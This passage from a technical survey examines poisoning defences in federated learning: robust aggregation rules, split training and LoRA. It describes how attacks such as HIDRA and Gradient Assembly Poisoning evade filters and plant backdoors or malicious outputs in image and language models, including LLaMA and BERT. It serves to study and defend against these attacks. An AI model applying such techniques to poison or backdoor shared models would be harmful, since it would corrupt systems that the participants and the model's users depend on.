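Updates have a "low-dimensional update structure" when the effective dimension r of the honest updates is far below d, the number of values in each update. Sending fewer values, as in split training, guarantees a low effective dimension because r cannot exceed d. A long update can also have a low effective dimension if honest clients differ mainly in a few directions. Khan and colleagues assume that updates contain few values, and a designer can choose that number. The effective dimension of a long update depends on the clients' data, so the designer has to measure it.

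A common definition of robustness compares the bias with the total variance, and by that standard the median can look as good as a much stronger rule. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) criticises this definition for obscuring the role of the dimension d, and notes that using the largest variance instead may improve a guarantee by a factor of √d.

### The number of clients sets a ceiling

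The effective dimension in a single round is at most n − m − 1, because n − m honest updates can differ from their average in at most that many independent directions. Similarly, two points always lie on a line and three in a plane. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the limit is 79, even if each update contains a million values.

Having far fewer updates than positions limits how much a better rule can help. In the earlier example, where every position varies independently with standard deviation σ, the total variance of a million positions is about 1,000,000σ². But 80 updates can vary in only 79 directions, which leaves a variance of about 12,500σ² in each. The largest spread is then about 112σ instead of σ, so a rule that limits the bias to 0.45 times the largest spread allows a bias of 50σ instead of 0.45σ. That is nine times better than the 447σ of a coordinate-wise rule, far short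 of a thousand times better. With ten clients, two of them malicious, the improvement is at most a factor of √7, or 2.6.

A bound "independent of d" therefore needs careful reading. The multiplying factor does not depend on d, but the spread that it multiplies may.

A project can measure effective dimension in a trial run that it believes to be free of attackers. In each round, the server computes the average squared distance of the updates from their mean and divides it by the largest variance in any direction. The server must see individual updates to do this, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. A low result from a trial with ten clients is weak evidence about a system with thousands, because ten honest updates cannot produce a value above nine.

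### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) calls an aggregation rule weak if its worst-case bias grows with √(εd), where ε is the malicious fraction and d is the number of values in an update, and strong if it grows only with √ε. The weak rules include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

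Strong rules use the values at all positions together. In the attack described earlier, each malicious value is an unremarkable 2.24σ from the honest average. But the server can measure the updates along the diagonal direction in which the attacker is pushing, where the million small deviations combine to put the malicious updates about 2,240σ from the honest average. With enough clients, the honest updates have a spread of only σ along that direction, because their deviations have different signs in different positions and largely cancel.

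To move the average by δ in some direction, an attacker who controls a share ε of the updates must place them, on average, δ/ε from the honest average in that direction. This adds at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction, measured from the honest average. For example, an attacker who controls 20% of the updates and wants a shift of 10 must place them 50 away on average, which adds at least 500 to the variance. A server that finds no unusual variance in any direction can therefore rule out a large shift.

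A rule called Filtering, from 2017, puts this into practice:

1. Find the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, average the updates and stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the updates that lie furthest from the average in that direction, or reduce their weight, and return to step 1.

The threshold is usually 4.5 to 9 times the largest variance among honest updates. The server has to estimate this variance in advance from updates it knows to be clean. If it sets the threshold too low, it discards honest clients.

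Step 1 has to be repeated because the attacker can place malicious updates in several directions. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a filter called divide-and-conquer that needs less computation because it finds the direction only once for each set of positions it examines. Choudhary and colleagues defeated it by placing one malicious update very far out in one direction, as a decoy, and the rest less far out in a perpendicular direction. The filter removed the decoy and accepted the others. In a test with 1,000 values per update, the attacker could increase the bias by moving all the malicious updates further out.

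### Why computing the direction seemed too slow

The standard way to find the direction of greatest variance uses a d × d table that records how every position varies with every other, and the time needed grows with d³. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 values. With cubic growth, a network with 1.7 million values would take about 23 years, and the server might have to repeat the calculation for every malicious update. Other strong rules are also hard to use on large updates. The Tukey median, which extends the ordinary median to many dimensions, takes exponential time with the best known algorithms, and a rule called SoS is impractical for more than about ten values.

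Implementers therefore split the updates into chunks, typically of 1,000 values, and filtered each chunk separately. The network with 1.7 million values needed 1,700 chunks, each with a manageable table of 1,000 × 1,000 entries.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the obstacle is fundamental. They prove that, for one family of inputs, any fast strong rule would also provide a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. But they also give a running time of about n²d for approximate methods, where n is the number of clients and d is the number of values in an update. This is much shorter than d³ when there are few clients. With 100 clients and 1.7 million values, n²d is 17 billion, while d³ is about 5 × 10¹⁸. Because 100 updates vary in at most 99 directions, a server can use a table of 100 × 100 comparisons between updates instead of one with 2.9 trillion entries, so the difficulty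 for a group of institutions lay largely in the implementation.

### HIDRA: an attack on chunked filters

Choudhary and colleagues designed the HIDRA attack to exploit the division into chunks. The attacker knows the server's rule and its threshold. In each chunk, all the malicious clients send the same values, which are the honest average shifted against its own direction. This pulls the overall average towards zero, so the model learns little from the round. The attacker chooses the size of the shift so that the variance just reaches the threshold and the filter removes nothing.

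With ε = 0.2 and a threshold of 4.5 times the honest variance, the paper's formula places the malicious values about 4.5σ from the honest average, where σ is now the largest spread within a chunk. This shifts the average by 0.91σ. If the server filtered the whole update at once, the total bias would be limited to that amount. Because it filters 1,700 chunks separately, the attacker can add a bias of 0.91σ in each, for a total of 0.91σ × √1,700, or about 37σ. The bias again grows with √d, because longer updates have more chunks. Choudhary and colleagues measured the bias for increasing numbers of values, and it matched the predicted curve almost exactly.

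They then tested the effect on accuracy with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All the clients' data came from the same distribution. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the server used chunked Filtering. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the digit and clothing image sets mentioned earlier.

| Dataset | Values per update | Attacker knows the honest updates | Attacker knows only its own clients' updates |
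|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

In several cases, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 10%, no better than guessing. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points in the same setting. HIDRA was just as damaging on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against No-Regret, a strong rule that adjusts weights more gradually. No-Regret was too slow to test on CIFAR-10.

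The effect of the malicious fraction, ε, differed between datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack caused a drop of 74 points at ε = 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the drop was just over 20 points at ε = 0.1, and the sharpest fall came between 0.1 and 0.2. Under a threat model with one malicious client in 20, the same attack could therefore be devastating or moderate, depending on the task.

Strong rules can still be useful despite HIDRA's success, because the attack depends on chunks and on a threshold that the attacker knows, and a server can avoid both. Choudhary and colleagues concede that HIDRA is not stealthy. Its malicious updates are all alike, so a defence built to look for them could find them.

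### RandEigen: filtering without chunks

Two years later, a group including two of HIDRA's three authors published a defence against it. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, describe a rule called RandEigen, which filters whole updates and needs no threshold based on clean data. It works as follows:

1. The server multiplies every update by the same random table, which shortens it while roughly preserving the distances between updates. With a million values per update, the short version has about 1,400.
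2. It estimates the direction in which the short updates vary most. It starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the table of variances, which turns it towards the direction of greatest variance.
3. It measures how far each update lies from the average in that direction. The furthest update is always removed. Any other is removed with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance, so an update half as far out has a 50% chance of removal.
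4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, with a tolerance of one part in 100,000. It also stops after 2εn repetitions, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain.
5. It averages the remaining updates at full length.

Step 4 replaces the threshold that HIDRA exploited. Removing outliers should lower the largest variance until none are left, and then the variance should settle.

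The running time is roughly proportional to n × d, the total number of values the server receives. Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen was about 15 times faster than Filtering with 1,000 values and more than 300 times faster with about 9,000. In training on images, with 100 clients and about 260,000 values per update, RandEigen took less than three seconds per round, while chunked Filtering took 32 to 42 seconds.

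The timings for larger models are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model of about 134 million parameters, using 20 clients. RandEigen took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per round, less than for the image network. It should have taken about 100 times as long if the time were proportional to n × d and the clients updated all of BERT. The BERT timings are therefore not a reliable indication of how long it takes to aggregate 134 million values.

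### Tests against poisoning

RandEigen stopped HIDRA in every setting that Lee and colleagues tested. The table shows the accuracy when 20% of clients were malicious. BERT classified the sentiment of short texts.

| Task | Average, no attack | Average, HIDRA | Chunked Filtering, HIDRA | RandEigen, HIDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
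| Sentiment, BERT | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Without an attack, RandEigen cost at most two points of accuracy compared with the plain average.

RandEigen also worked well against older attacks. Two image backdoors succeeded 20% to 35% of the time under the plain average and 3% to 14% under RandEigen. The success rate of a backdoor in BERT fell from 100% to 6.6%. For an attack that made the image classifiers mislabel chosen inputs, the rate fell from 100% to 10%, while chunked Filtering reduced it only to 30%. For two data-poisoning attacks on ordinary training, without separate clients, it fell from about 90% to below 5%.

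Lee and colleagues count ten attacks but name nine, which makes ten if HIDRA on images and HIDRA on text are separate attacks. More importantly, none of the nine was designed to beat RandEigen. The paper's threat model allows an attacker who knows everything except the server's random choices, but such an attacker would not rely on HIDRA, which targets chunks and a threshold that RandEigen does not have. The tests show that RandEigen repairs a known weakness, but they give much less information about what an attacker could do after studying the new rule.

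Lee and colleagues exclude from RandEigen's scope any attack that succeeds without biasing individual rounds much. PoisonedFL is designed to work this way, adding up modest pushes in a constant direction over thousands of rounds, and is not among the nine attacks. RandEigen also assumes an honest server that can read every update and knows roughly what share of clients is malicious.

### Honest clients that the filter removes

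A filter that looks for unusual updates will also remove some honest ones. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) provides independent evidence of how often this happens. In its experiments, 30 clients fine-tuned language models, and the server filtered their updates with RandEigen. Some clients trained on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would later let them prove that the model had used their data. The server was the adversary and used the filter to remove the watermarked updates.

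The filter removed more than 90% of the watermarked clients, but about half of the clients it removed (48% to 54%) had no watermark. The effect on the model was small, with the error measure rising by at most 0.34%.

When Huang and colleagues eliminated the difference between watermarked and clean clients, the filter still removed clients. It discarded about 40% of the watermarked ones, and 93% of all the clients it removed were clean. Random removal would produce close to the same percentage, because 28 of the 30 clients were clean. A hospital with unusual patients could be excluded in many rounds even if nobody is attacking, and overall accuracy might not reveal the exclusion.

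The third stopping condition is meant to prevent excessive removal by stopping the filter once no more than (1 − 5ε)n of the n updates remain. At ε = 1/12, this limit is 7/12 of the updates. At ε = 0.2, the value used in the main tests, the limit is zero, so the condition offers no protection.

### What the proofs guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove a bound only for ε up to 1/12, or one malicious client in a round of twelve. They report that in experiments the rule still worked at 0.2 and gave similar results up to 0.33. The proof also assumes that the honest updates are stable, which means roughly that removing a fraction 5ε of them never moves their average by more than √20 times the largest spread.

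Under these conditions, the expected bias is at most √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the largest spread. This factor does not depend on d, but it is very large, at 116 when ε = 1/12. It also rises as the malicious fraction falls, reaching 903 at 1%, although fewer attackers should do less harm. The proof therefore shows that the bias does not grow with the length of the update, but not that it is small. A further step shows that shortening the updates barely changes the chance of removing any one of them, but this step holds with a probability of only about 64% when d is a million.

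Allouah and colleagues have a much tighter result for a different strong rule, CAF. CAF starts by giving every update a weight of 1. At each step, it finds the direction in which the weighted updates vary most. It then reduces each update's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the average in that direction, so the furthest update's weight drops to zero. CAF stops when the weights add up to less than n − 2m and returns the weighted average from the step where the greatest variance was smallest. Like RandEigen, it needs no estimate of the honest variance, only an upper limit on m.

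They prove that CAF's bias is at most √κ times the largest spread for any m below n/2, where

κ = 6m/(n − m) × (1 + m/(n − 2m))²

The table compares the proved factors. The last column gives the worst-case factor √(εd), omitting constants, for a coordinate-wise rule applied to updates of a million values.

| Malicious share of the round | CAF | RandEigen | Coordinate-wise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
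| 1% | 0.25 | 903 | 100 |
| 1/12 | 0.81 | 116 | 289 |
| 20% | 1.6 | No proof | 447 |
| 40% | 6.0 | No proof | 632 |

At 1%, RandEigen's guarantee is weaker than that of a coordinate-wise rule even with a million values. It compares even worse in a round with few clients, because the effective dimension cannot exceed the number of honest clients. The tests suggest that RandEigen may perform far better than its proof guarantees, but CAF is better supported for a threat model that needs a mathematical guarantee.

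CAF is also practical, because a version that approximates the direction of greatest variance takes time proportional to m × n × d × log d and never builds a d × d table. Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first strong rule with a running time close to n × d, but CAF had come close to that a few months earlier. Choudhary and colleagues also mention a 2019 algorithm by Dong, Hopkins and Li with a similar running time, although its analysis requires additional information about the attack.

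Allouah and colleagues tested CAF on a network with 431,080 parameters while adding random noise to protect the clients' data. When five of the 15 clients were malicious and relabelled their MNIST data, accuracy stayed near 90%. The best of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median barely exceeded 50%. A strong rule helps most with such noise, because the noise varies equally in all directions and so raises the effective dimension. In their system, replacing CAF with the trimmed mean makes the theoretical error due to privacy about n times larger. They tested four older attacks but not HIDRA. CAF has neither the chunks nor the fixed threshold that HIDRA relies on, but like RandEigen it still needs testing against an attack designed for it.

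## Designs that send smaller updates

The bias an attacker can force on the median or the trimmed mean grows with √(εd), so a design with a smaller d should be harder to poison. In split training, LoRA and prediction sharing, the client sends less, so an attacker can't directly change most of the model's values. In other designs, the client sends the whole update and the server checks a compressed copy. This saves the server time, but it still averages the full updates, so an attacker who gets past the check can change all d values.

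All the examples in the table except LoRA and prediction sharing refer to VGG11, an image network with about 9.2 million values in its standard ten-class version.

| Design | What the server combines | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | The whole update | 9.2 million values |
| SplitFed | The first layers | 75,648 values if clients hold two layers |
| Prediction sharing | Predictions on public examples | 10,000 values for 1,000 images in ten classes |
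| LoRA, rank 8 | Two thin matrices instead of one large one | 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million |
| Personal last layers | Everything except the last layer | 9.2 million values less 5,130 |
| Compressed check | The whole update, after checking a short copy | 9.2 million values, with a copy of 4,096 |

### How SplitFed trains a model

In plain split learning, clients take turns, and each passes its updated layers to the next. SplitFed lets them work in parallel and needs two servers:

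1. Each client runs a batch of examples through the first layers of the network and sends the outputs of the cut layer to the main server, along with the correct labels.
2. The main server runs these outputs through the remaining layers and compares the predictions with the labels.
3. It updates its own layers and sends each client the gradient at the cut layer.
4. Each client uses that gradient to update its own layers.
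5. The clients send their layers to a second server, the Fed Server, which averages them and returns the result.

A robust rule replaces the average in step 5. It sees only the clients' layers.

### Accuracy lost at three cuts

Khan and colleagues tested whether sending smaller updates makes poisoning harder. They used 100 clients on CIFAR-10, 20 of them malicious. For FEMNIST, the server drew 100 of 3,550 writers in each round. They used Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack, in which malicious clients set every position in their update to the honest average minus γ times the standard deviation of the honest values, where γ is the largest value the server's rule lets through.

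They split each network at three places. The table gives the accuracy lost to the attack, in percentage points.

| Network and rule | Earliest cut | Middle cut | Latest cut | Ordinary federated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 | 49.3 |
| AlexNet, median | 7.42 | 26.34 | 29.1 | 29.19 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 | 47 |
| VGG11, median | 6.81 | 36.92 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
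| FEMNIST network, trimmed mean | 0 | 2.3 | 8 | 18 |
| FEMNIST network, median | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8 |

Khan and colleagues summarise this as a loss five times lower than in federated learning. The loss is at least five times lower in six of the 18 such comparisons possible from the table. Four of the six are the FEMNIST results at the earliest and middle cuts. The other two are AlexNet with the trimmed mean and VGG11 with the median, both at the earliest cut. At the latest cut, VGG11 loses almost as much as it does without a split.

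The FEMNIST results are weaker evidence than they look. When Khan and colleagues attacked in every round at the learning rate they used for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell below 10%. They then reduced the learning rate to a tenth and let several rounds pass before the attack began, and the table shows only this milder test. The two designs also differed in accuracy without an attack, since the FEMNIST network reached 87% at the earliest cut but only 75% to 81% in ordinary federated training.

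One of the AlexNet baselines may also be wrong. According to the paper's text, the median beats the trimmed mean by 8% to 10% in ordinary training, but the AlexNet figures differ by 20 points. Khan and colleagues fixed the random seed and report no variation between runs.

They also varied the malicious fraction from 2% to 30% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy began to slip at 2% and fell sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet with the middle cut had an accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing. As the fraction rose, accuracy fell more slowly under SplitFed than in ordinary training. With the trimmed mean, going from 10% to 15% malicious clients lowered AlexNet's accuracy by a further 4 points under SplitFed and 11 points without the split.

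### Whether the number of values explains the result

Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension, but they don't say how many values the clients sent at each cut. For the standard version of VGG11, the layer sizes give the numbers:

| Cut in VGG11 | Values in a client's update | Outputs sent per image | Loss, trimmed mean | Loss, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 75,648 | 8,192 | 14.68 | 6.81 |
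| Middle | 960,896 | 4,096 | 40.93 | 36.92 |
| Latest | 4,500,864 | 2,048 | 46 | 39.5 |
| None | 9,225,610 | None | 47 | 39.5 |

At the middle cut, a client sends about a tenth of the model, which would reduce the possible bias to about a third if honest updates varied equally in every position. Accuracy still fell by almost as much as without a split, so a third of the bias was apparently enough to cause most of the loss. A designer can't assume that reducing d tenfold will reduce the harm in proportion.

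The earliest cut helps a great deal, but it changes several things at once. The attacker controls fewer values, and these belong to the first layers, which usually detect simple features such as edges and colours. Damage there may matter less than damage to the layers that distinguish a cat from a dog. The main server also keeps training the later layers, which may learn to compensate for the damage.

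Three further tests could separate these causes:

- In ordinary federated training, let the malicious clients change only the first two layers. If the loss stays near 47 points, the protection in SplitFed comes from the server's control of the later layers. If it falls to about 15, restricting the attacker is enough.
- In the same setting, let them change 75,648 values in the later layers instead. Any difference from the previous test is due to the choice of layers, since the number of values is the same.
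- In SplitFed, keep the earliest cut but make the clients' layers wider. This raises the number of values without giving the attacker a different part of the network.

The second table also shows that cutting earlier shrinks the update but makes each image produce more outputs at the cut. With 500 images per client and the earliest cut, each client sends the main server about 4.1 million output values in one pass through its data, 54 times as many as its update contains. The robust rule does not cover these outputs. Khan and colleagues did not attack them but proposed doing so as future work.

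An early cut also gives a malicious server more control. Tajalli and colleagues showed this by planting backdoors in LeNet from the server side. A threat model for split training should therefore specify where the network is cut and which party the designer trusts less.

### False labels and tampered outputs

Data poisoning easily reaches the layers beyond the cut, because the main server trains them on the labels that clients send. Ismail and Shukla (2023), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, tested this on a network that sorted heartbeat recordings into five types. Five clients took part, and the Fed Server used a plain average. Malicious clients gave all their recordings the same label. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

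| Cut | No malicious clients | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the second layer | 88.9% | 87.0% | 33.9% |
| After the third layer | 88.9% | about 75% | 26.5% |

The later cut was again more vulnerable, although the attacker never wrote an update directly. On handwritten digits, with four of ten clients malicious, accuracy fell from about 96.5% to 89.9% with the earlier cut and to 86.1% with the later one. Ismail and Shukla report drops relative to the original accuracy, so the 61.89% drop they give for the first heartbeat network is a loss of 55 percentage points. Anyone comparing their results with those of Khan and colleagues has to convert them first.

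At the earlier cut, one malicious client in five barely affected the heartbeat model, but two in five ruined it. The study tested only SplitFed, so it doesn't show whether SplitFed is safer than ordinary federated training against false labels.

*Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) tested attacks on the outputs that clients send in plain split learning, with clients taking turns. A malicious client sent a mixture of 10% real output and 90% random noise, scaled to the normal length. With four malicious clients out of 20, the network failed completely to learn CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, with three malicious clients out of 12, training still converged quickly under the same attack. Training on digits became unstable when malicious clients instead used false labels or reversed the gradient they received.

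The defence needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. To withstand four, the server randomly divides the 20 clients into five groups of four, so at least one group is entirely honest. Each group trains its own copy of the model. The server tests all five copies on 3,000 shared examples, keeps the best one and starts the next round from it. With five malicious clients, one more than planned, only 6.6% of random divisions would put a malicious client in every group.

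A malicious client could still behave well during the test and then pass on different layers. To catch this, the server has the first client of every new group run the shared examples through the layers it received. At least one of these five clients is honest, so the server would detect the switch from that client's outputs.

The server discards four-fifths of the training in each round, so a variant trains the winning group four more times to compensate. Both versions trained successfully on CIFAR-10 under the noise attack. Park and colleagues also included SplitFed in the comparison, but they added their own grouping and testing to it, so their results don't show how tampered outputs affect SplitFed without a defence.

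### Sharing predictions instead of parameters

*Cronus* (2019), by Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, gave Khan and colleagues the idea that large updates are easier to poison. In its design, each client trains its own model, runs it on a public set of unlabelled examples and sends the predictions instead of the model's parameters. The server combines the predictions with a robust rule, and the clients use the result as extra training data.

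The number of values each client sends now depends on the public set, not the model. A thousand images in ten classes give 10,000 predictions, whether a client's network has a million parameters or a billion. Clients can also use different networks.

Predictions have another advantage over parameters: a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the server can reject a value such as −91. If ten clients have equal weight, one of them can shift an averaged probability by at most 0.1, even without a robust aggregation rule. An attacker can still cause that shift on every example in every round, and several malicious clients can cause a larger one.

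The main difficulty is finding public data that resemble the clients' own. Hospitals, for example, may find no public scans from comparable machines and patients. Where such data exist, they also give an attacker who controls only fake clients the real examples it would otherwise lack.

### LoRA as a smaller target

LoRA freezes a network's original weights and trains a small correction to them. Large language models commonly contain matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million values. At rank 8, LoRA replaces the update to such a matrix with the product of two thin matrices, A with 4,096 × 8 values and B with 8 × 4,096. The client then sends 65,536 values, 256 times fewer than in the full update. If the √(εd) formula applied directly to these values, the possible bias would be 16 times smaller.

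*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence called Horus on this argument. Clients add LoRA only to the first and last layers, and the server never receives the rest of the model. The server screens clients by the singular values of A, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its independent directions. It treats a client as suspect if these values are unusually even or unusually uneven. It then averages the remaining A's and B's separately, giving more weight to those whose main direction agrees with the previous round's.

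In tests with ten clients, 20% of them malicious, Horus was the most accurate of nine defences in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and data distribution. On CIFAR-10, it beat the strongest rival by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Accuracy was still low, between 34% and 57% on CIFAR-10, partly because the clients had very different data and used two unrelated kinds of network.

Another test bears on the question Khan and colleagues left open. Sharing all the parameters of only the first and last layers gave 12.9 points more accuracy under attack than sharing every layer. It also gave more stable results than LoRA on two randomly chosen layers, although LoRA sends far fewer values. Using LoRA on the first and last layers worked better still. The choice of layers therefore matters independently of the size of the update.

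The screening in Horus has a serious gap because both the score and the weights depend on proportions and directions, not on size. If a malicious client multiplies its A by 1,000, its score and weight stay the same, but its contribution to the average grows a thousandfold. The formulas in Zhang and colleagues' paper include no limit on size, so a designer who adopts Horus should add norm-bounding. The six attacks in the main comparison are mostly designed to be inconspicuous, which may be why the problem did not show up.

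### When A and B look normal but their product does not

The server in Horus averages A and B separately, as do many systems that combine LoRA with federated learning. But the model uses the product AB, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. Suppose A and B are single numbers. One client sends A = 1 and B = 1, and another sends A = −1 and B = −1. Both products are 1, so each client's update would raise the weight by 1. But A and B both average to 0, so the server leaves the weight unchanged.

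That error occurs even without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit the same gap. Suppose two honest clients send (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), each with a product of 1, and a malicious client sends (2, 2), with a product of 4. Both of the malicious client's numbers also appear in an honest update, so checking A alone or B alone reveals nothing unusual. Including the malicious client raises both averages from 1.25 to 1.5, which increases the change to the weight from 1.56 to 2.25.

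*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack on this weakness called Gradient Assembly Poisoning. Before training starts, the attacker fine-tunes its own copy of the model to give wrong answers to chosen questions, which yields target matrices A and B. In every round, each malicious client sends matrices that pull the averages towards these targets but stay close to its own previous matrices and to the last average the server sent out. The malicious clients don't need to communicate during training.

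Dong and colleagues tested five language models with ten clients, two of them malicious. A limit on update length and a method that looks for updates in unusual directions caught none of the malicious updates. A third detection method, which looks for suspiciously similar clients, caught 1.2% of them.

The damage varied widely, and ChatGLM-6B was affected most. Its average number of grammar errors per answer rose from 3.9 to 13.3, and the share of its answers with malicious content rose from 0.3% to 5.6%. For LLaMA-7B, that share rose from 1.4% to 6.6%. The paper's headline figure, an increase of over 800% in errors, refers to LLaMA-7B's answers on geography and engineering, where the error rate rose from 0.8% to 7.6%.

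The results for LLaMA-13B contradict each other. According to the introduction, the attack lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference answers, from 0.83 to 0.71, but the results table shows the score rising from 0.77 to 0.83.

These tests show that a short update is not automatically safe. Dong and colleagues did not run the attack on full updates, so the tests don't establish that LoRA is easier to poison than full fine-tuning. The server also used a plain average, so it is unclear how much a median or a filter would have helped. The attack pulls A and B towards their targets separately, with small steps in a constant direction, much as PoisonedFL does with ordinary updates, so some of its success may have little to do with the product of A and B.

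The remedy that Dong and colleagues suggest is to check AB as well. They did not test it, and they warn that computing the product gives up some of LoRA's efficiency. For checks based on length, the cost can be small, because the server can find the length of AB without computing the product:

‖AB‖² = trace(AᵀA · BBᵀ)

Here Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. AᵀA and BBᵀ are both 8 × 8, and computing them takes about 520,000 multiplications, compared with 134 million for the full product. A similar formula gives the distance between two clients' products, so the server could run Krum on the products too.

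Checking the product still leaves the averaging error. Giving all clients the same fixed A and letting them train only B can remove it. The average of the products then equals A times the average of the B's, and each client sends half as many values. But the model can learn less because every correction has to use the same A.

### Checking a compressed copy

A server that receives full updates can shorten them by random projection before it looks for outliers, as RandEigen and ABBR do. Each value in the shortened update is a scaled sum of the original values with random signs.

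This preserves distances on average. Suppose two updates differ by (3, 4), a distance of 5. If we give each coordinate a random sign and add them, the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7 with equal probability. The squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, or 5². One such sum gives a poor estimate of the distance, but averaging the squares of a few thousand gives a good one.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use the short copies to decide how much weight each client gets and then apply those weights to the full updates. They give a length L that suffices to keep all squared distances between n updates within a relative error α, except with probability p:

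L = (18/α²) × (n + 2 ln(2/p))

The formula for L does not depend on the model's size. For 50 clients, an error of 10% and a failure probability of 1%, it gives an L of about 109,000. Zuo and colleagues used 4,096, for which the formula guarantees only an error of about 52%. By their analysis, an error that large can multiply the bound on the squared bias by (1 + α)/(1 − α), or about 3.1. They call the speed-up "almost for free", a description that most of their measurements support better than this guarantee does.

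They tested four rules with 50 clients. The table gives a selection of their results, including some on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The accuracy reported is the highest reached in any round, so it doesn't show damage that occurs late in training.

| Rule, dataset and attack | Malicious share | Accuracy, full updates | Accuracy, short copies | Server time, full | Server time, short |
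|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10, random noise | 10% | 67.5% | 67.2% | 7.9 s | 0.07 s |
| Geometric median, CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* | 30% | 68.8% | 72.8% | 1.4 s | 0.14 s |
| Bulyan, TinyImageNet, *A Little Is Enough* | 30% | 49.7% | 42.7% | 9.1 s | 0.22 s |
| Geometric median, TinyImageNet, reversed signs | 30% | Did not converge | Did not converge | 3.8 s | 0.33 s |

Compression made the rules 10 to 100 times faster in these cases but did not make them stronger, as the last row shows most clearly. A distance-based rule produces much the same decisions from the short copies, including the wrong ones. The method doesn't work with the median or the trimmed mean, because the projection mixes the positions that these rules process one by one.

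The attacker must not know the random signs before sending its update, because it could use them to make a large change that leaves the short copy the same. Suppose an update has two values and both signs are plus, so the short copy is the sum of the two values. An honest update of (3, 4) gives 7. An attacker who knows the signs can send (103, −96), which also gives 7 although it is a distance of 141 from the honest update. When a server shortens 9.2 million values to 4,096, an update can change in more than nine million independent directions without changing the short copy.

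The server can defend against this by drawing new signs in every round, after all the updates have arrived. A fixed seed in published code would reveal the signs to an attacker. Zuo and colleagues mention redrawing the signs as an option against adaptive attacks, but did not test an attacker who knows them. A threat model for a server that uses random projection should state when the server draws the signs and who can predict them.

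*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks each client's update using only five numbers. The server compresses the update with an ordinary lossy compressor, which discards some detail to save space. It records how much the file shrinks and four measures of how the update changes. Clients whose numbers are far from the majority's get less weight in a median of the full updates. The server computes the numbers itself because a malicious client could lie about them.

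With nine of 25 clients malicious, this defence was the most accurate of those compared in 7 of 18 settings and within 1.7 points of the best in the others. It can be used without knowing how many clients are malicious. In these tests, though, all the clients' data came from the same distribution, and the method relies on honest updates compressing in similar ways, which is less likely among hospitals with different patients. Shome and Eiers argue that an attack strong enough to matter will usually alter the five numbers. But an attacker who knows the compressor could search for a harmful update that leaves them unchanged, and five numbers place few restrictions on an update with millions of values.

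### Keeping the last layer private

The bias also depends on how much honest clients disagree, so a design can limit an attacker by reducing that disagreement as well as by sending fewer values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the disagreement by letting every client keep its own last layer. The clients share only the earlier layers, which turn an input into a list of useful features.

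Suppose one hospital sees mostly lung cancer and another mostly skin cancer. If they share a whole model, each pulls the last layer towards its own patients, and the robust rule cannot distinguish this from an attack. With a private last layer, each hospital first fits that layer to its own data and then sends an update to the shared features. If one set of features can serve every hospital, the honest updates become more alike as training goes on, which makes a malicious update easier to distinguish. Toso and colleagues prove that the error caused by differences between clients disappears with enough data and training if such a set of features exists, the malicious fraction is small and training starts close to a good set of features.

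In the image tests, each round had 50 honest clients and five malicious ones, and the server used Krum or the trimmed mean after averaging each update with its nearest neighbours. In one attack, malicious clients copied an honest client to give that client too much influence. Under this attack with Krum, a fully shared model reached 46.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and keeping the last layers private raised this to 88.5%. On FEMNIST, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 92.4%.

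The updates hardly shrank, because the last layer is usually a tiny part of a network. In VGG11, it holds 5,130 of 9.2 million values. The reduction in d therefore explains little of the improvement.

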